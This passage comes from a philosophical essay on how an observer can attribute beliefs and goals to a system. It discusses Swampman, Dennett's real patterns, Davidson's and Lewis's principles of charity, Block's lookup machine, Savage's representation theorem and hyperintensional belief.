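However, a system's history may not single out one goal. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in its ancestors' ponds most of those were flies. Selection favoured snapping at flies and at small dark moving things in general, so it is unclear whether a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. People also do not want what evolution selected them for, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

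Donald Davidson's "Swampman" raises a deeper problem for these theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a man. The copy behaves just as the man would have, but it has no history, so on these theories it has no beliefs or desires. Millikan and others accept this conclusion and reply that a theory of actual organisms need not match our intuitions about such an accident. An observer who wanted only to predict the copy's behavior would still attribute beliefs to it.

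Some biologists and cognitive scientists look for a goal in what the system does now. A living thing has to keep itself in existence, and they treat this as its most fundamental goal. Virgo and colleagues suggest formalising this idea by letting the good set contain every state in which the system still exists. But a doorstop also continues to exist, so the definition would have to distinguish maintaining oneself from being durable.

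### How closely agent and environment are intertwined

Virgo and colleagues suggest that a detective's beliefs deserve more weight than a doorstop's because the detective is more closely intertwined with the environment, but there is still no measure of how intertwined an agent is. Such a measure would have to consider how many different beliefs the agent can have, whether they change with its inputs, and whether its success depends on those changes. Counting beliefs would not be enough, since the flower with a clock has two beliefs but responds to nothing.

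Even with a good measure of this kind, an observer probably could not choose between goals. The two-door device has the same five counts, and responds to the same signals, whether it wants the food or wants to avoid it. The measure would help the observer decide whether to attribute beliefs at all. Virgo and colleagues also mention that an attribution may be more useful if its model is simpler than the true environment, so the observer must again weigh simplicity against accuracy.

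All the criteria depend on choices about boundaries, variables or possible goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It starts from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. It concludes that whether a system meets such conditions depends on commitments made independently of the system, and that this would also be true under other definitions of agency.

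### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that there are facts about what an agent believes, even though the observer has to make so many choices, and that these are facts about patterns. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if the description contains some errors. Dennett had earlier imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics. They would still miss a pattern if they didn't see that very different movements, such as phoning a broker or typing an order, can all be ways of buying the same shares.

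Dennett accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. A critic can object that this concedes too much, because the reality of a pattern does not make the attitudes used to describe it real. The two main descriptions of the two-door device summarise exactly the same behaviour, so the pattern is real under both, but one includes a desire for food and the other an aversion to it.

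The best reply is in *True Believers*, where Dennett imagines giving a thermostat more and more ways to sense the room and act on it. At first, the same device could have controlled something else, such as the level of water in a tank. As its connections to the room multiply, fewer interpretations fit, until its states could hardly be about anything but the room's temperature. Similarly, a reversed description is much harder to fit to an animal that can see, smell and taste food than to a device that only hears "left" and "right". But this reply is an expectation about complicated agents, and the trivial attribution fits them too.

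### Rationality as a constraint on interpretation

Davidson and David Lewis thought an interpreter needs more than a good fit. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, an interpreter should take the other person to be mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. He argued that we can't attribute beliefs at all without doing this, because we can recognise a false belief only against a background of true ones. If the two-door signals really are right 85% of the time, an interpreter following this principle would favour the description in which the device trusts them.

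Charity about beliefs also affects which goals an observer can attribute. If the signals are right only 60% of the time, an observer who insists that the device's belief about them is true cannot call it overconfident, and must say that a wrong door is between about 31 and 54 times as bad for the device as one more signal. An observer who allows overconfidence and keeps q = 0.85 can choose any number from 14 to 63.

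Lewis's version, which began with *Radical Interpretation* (1974), allows for more error. The interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that agent's life. If an animal grew up with reliable signals and someone rewired them yesterday, the interpreter should assume it still trusts them today. Lewis later stressed that fitting the behaviour is far from sufficient, because strange enough beliefs and desires can together produce any behaviour. The rescaled payoffs in the umbrella example are a mild case of this.

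Charity can mislead because people are not very rational. An interpreter who is too charitable will explain the effect of irrelevant digits on prices as a considered preference. Armstrong and Mindermann could also object that charity is the kind of normative assumption they mean, and that it comes from the interpreter, not the evidence. Davidson and Lewis would largely agree that it comes from the interpreter but deny that this makes the attributions arbitrary. On their view, to have a belief just is to be open to interpretation under these constraints, so there is no hidden fact for the interpreter to get wrong. Davidson compared the remaining choice between attributions to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. That comparison fits the two-door device less well, because there the choice is between wanting something and wanting to avoid it. It is also unclear what it would be reasonable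 for a machine to believe and want when its life is nothing like ours.

### Matching structure inside the agent

Realists about representation, of whom Jerry Fodor was the best known, hold that an agent believes something only if it has an internal state that stands for it and helps to cause what the agent does. Ned Block gave them a strong argument in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation of limited length and looks up what to say. Its conversation would be as sensible as a person's, but most people would not credit it with understanding. If they are right, behaviour alone does not settle whether a system has beliefs.

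Dennett replied to such realists with an example from computer chess. A programmer says that a rival's program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description is true and useful, but the program need not contain any explicit statement of it, since the tendency emerges from many other instructions. A realist can answer that a program may follow a rule without storing it, and that the positions of the pieces, which it does store, are a better example of what it believes. That seems fair, but it means no longer attributing some beliefs that we ordinarily attribute without hesitation.

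The realist's requirement distinguishes between some machines that follow the same policy. A two-door device that stores a count has a state for the balance of the evidence, whereas one that stores the list of signals has to calculate it. But examining the count would not reveal whether it stands for "probably left" or "probably right". Researchers who decode beliefs from a network's activations face the same problem, and usually solve it by checking which feature of the world the activations correlate with. Realists therefore still need a theory of what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another, and many base theirs on causes or biological function.

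### Do representation theorems reveal beliefs?

Savage's theorem shows that an agent with suitable preferences acts *as if* it had certain probabilities and maximised expected utility. Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that this does not show the agent has those probabilities. The same preferences also fit strengths of belief that are not probabilities, if the agent combines them with utilities in a different way.

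Suppose strength of belief is b = 1 + 9p, where p is probability, so that it runs from 1 to 10. The person who gives rain a probability of 0.2 then believes in rain with strength 2.8 and in dry weather with strength 8.2. These add up to 11, but a certainty has strength 10, so they break the rules of probability. Suppose also that the person subtracts 1 from each strength before multiplying it by the payoff. Carrying the umbrella is then worth −9 and leaving it −18, which is nine times the original −1 and −2, so every choice stays the same. This differs from the trade-off between probability and payoff because the payoffs stay fixed and the rule for combining them with beliefs changes.

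Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg raised further objections in 2011. Real people often violate the axioms, so the theorems do not apply to them. If we define degrees of belief as whatever the theorem delivers, the term no longer refers to the states we ordinarily use to explain people's choices. The theorems also can't show that people ought to maximise expected utility, since an agent can be described as maximising it without actually doing so.

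A defender can say that the 1-to-10 scale is only a clumsy notation for the same beliefs, as Fahrenheit is for temperature, and that we use probabilities because they make the rule for choosing simpler. This is persuasive if degrees of belief are part of a convenient summary of an agent's preferences. It is less persuasive to a realist, who thinks that the agent either adds up its evidence according to the rules of probability or does not. The work on attribution claims only that a system behaves as if it had certain beliefs, so it avoids some of this dispute but can't settle it.

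### Seven biscuits and the square root of 49

A child may know that there are seven biscuits in a jar without knowing that the square of their number is 49. The framework of McGregor and colleagues treats these as one belief, and so does the other formal work on attribution, in which a belief is a set of possible states or a probability for each state. Both also treat wanting seven biscuits and wanting a number of biscuits whose square is 49 as one goal. Philosophers call distinctions this fine *hyperintensional*.

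Realists about representation can easily explain the difference. The child has an internal state that represents the number as seven, and none that represents its square. McGregor and colleagues also think that the form of a belief matters for explaining delays and mistakes. Someone who has to work out the square takes longer to answer and sometimes gets it wrong. If adding up signals takes time, the device that stores them all will respond more slowly after a long list, while the device that keeps a count will not. Their framework treats the two devices as identical because it records which action comes at each step, but not how long the agent takes to produce it.

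Robert Stalnaker gave the best-known defence of beliefs as sets of possible states. On his account, a child who doubts that the square of seven is 49 is uncertain about words, specifically whether the sentence that says so expresses a truth. This is ordinary uncertainty, because the sentence could have meant something else. An observer can model this by treating questions as inputs and answers as actions. The hidden state then includes which answer the teacher will mark as correct, and the child is sure of the answer to "Are there seven?" but unsure of the answer to "Is the square 49?"

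This works well for a child in front of a teacher, but it is less convincing for someone who knows what all the words mean and has not done the sum. The observer would also need a separate uncertainty for every calculation the agent has not yet done, and a rule for removing each uncertainty once the calculation is done. Bayes' rule does not provide this, because squaring a number gives the agent no new signal from the environment. The missing distinction makes no difference to the behavior of agents as simple as a thermostat, which answer no questions and do no sums.
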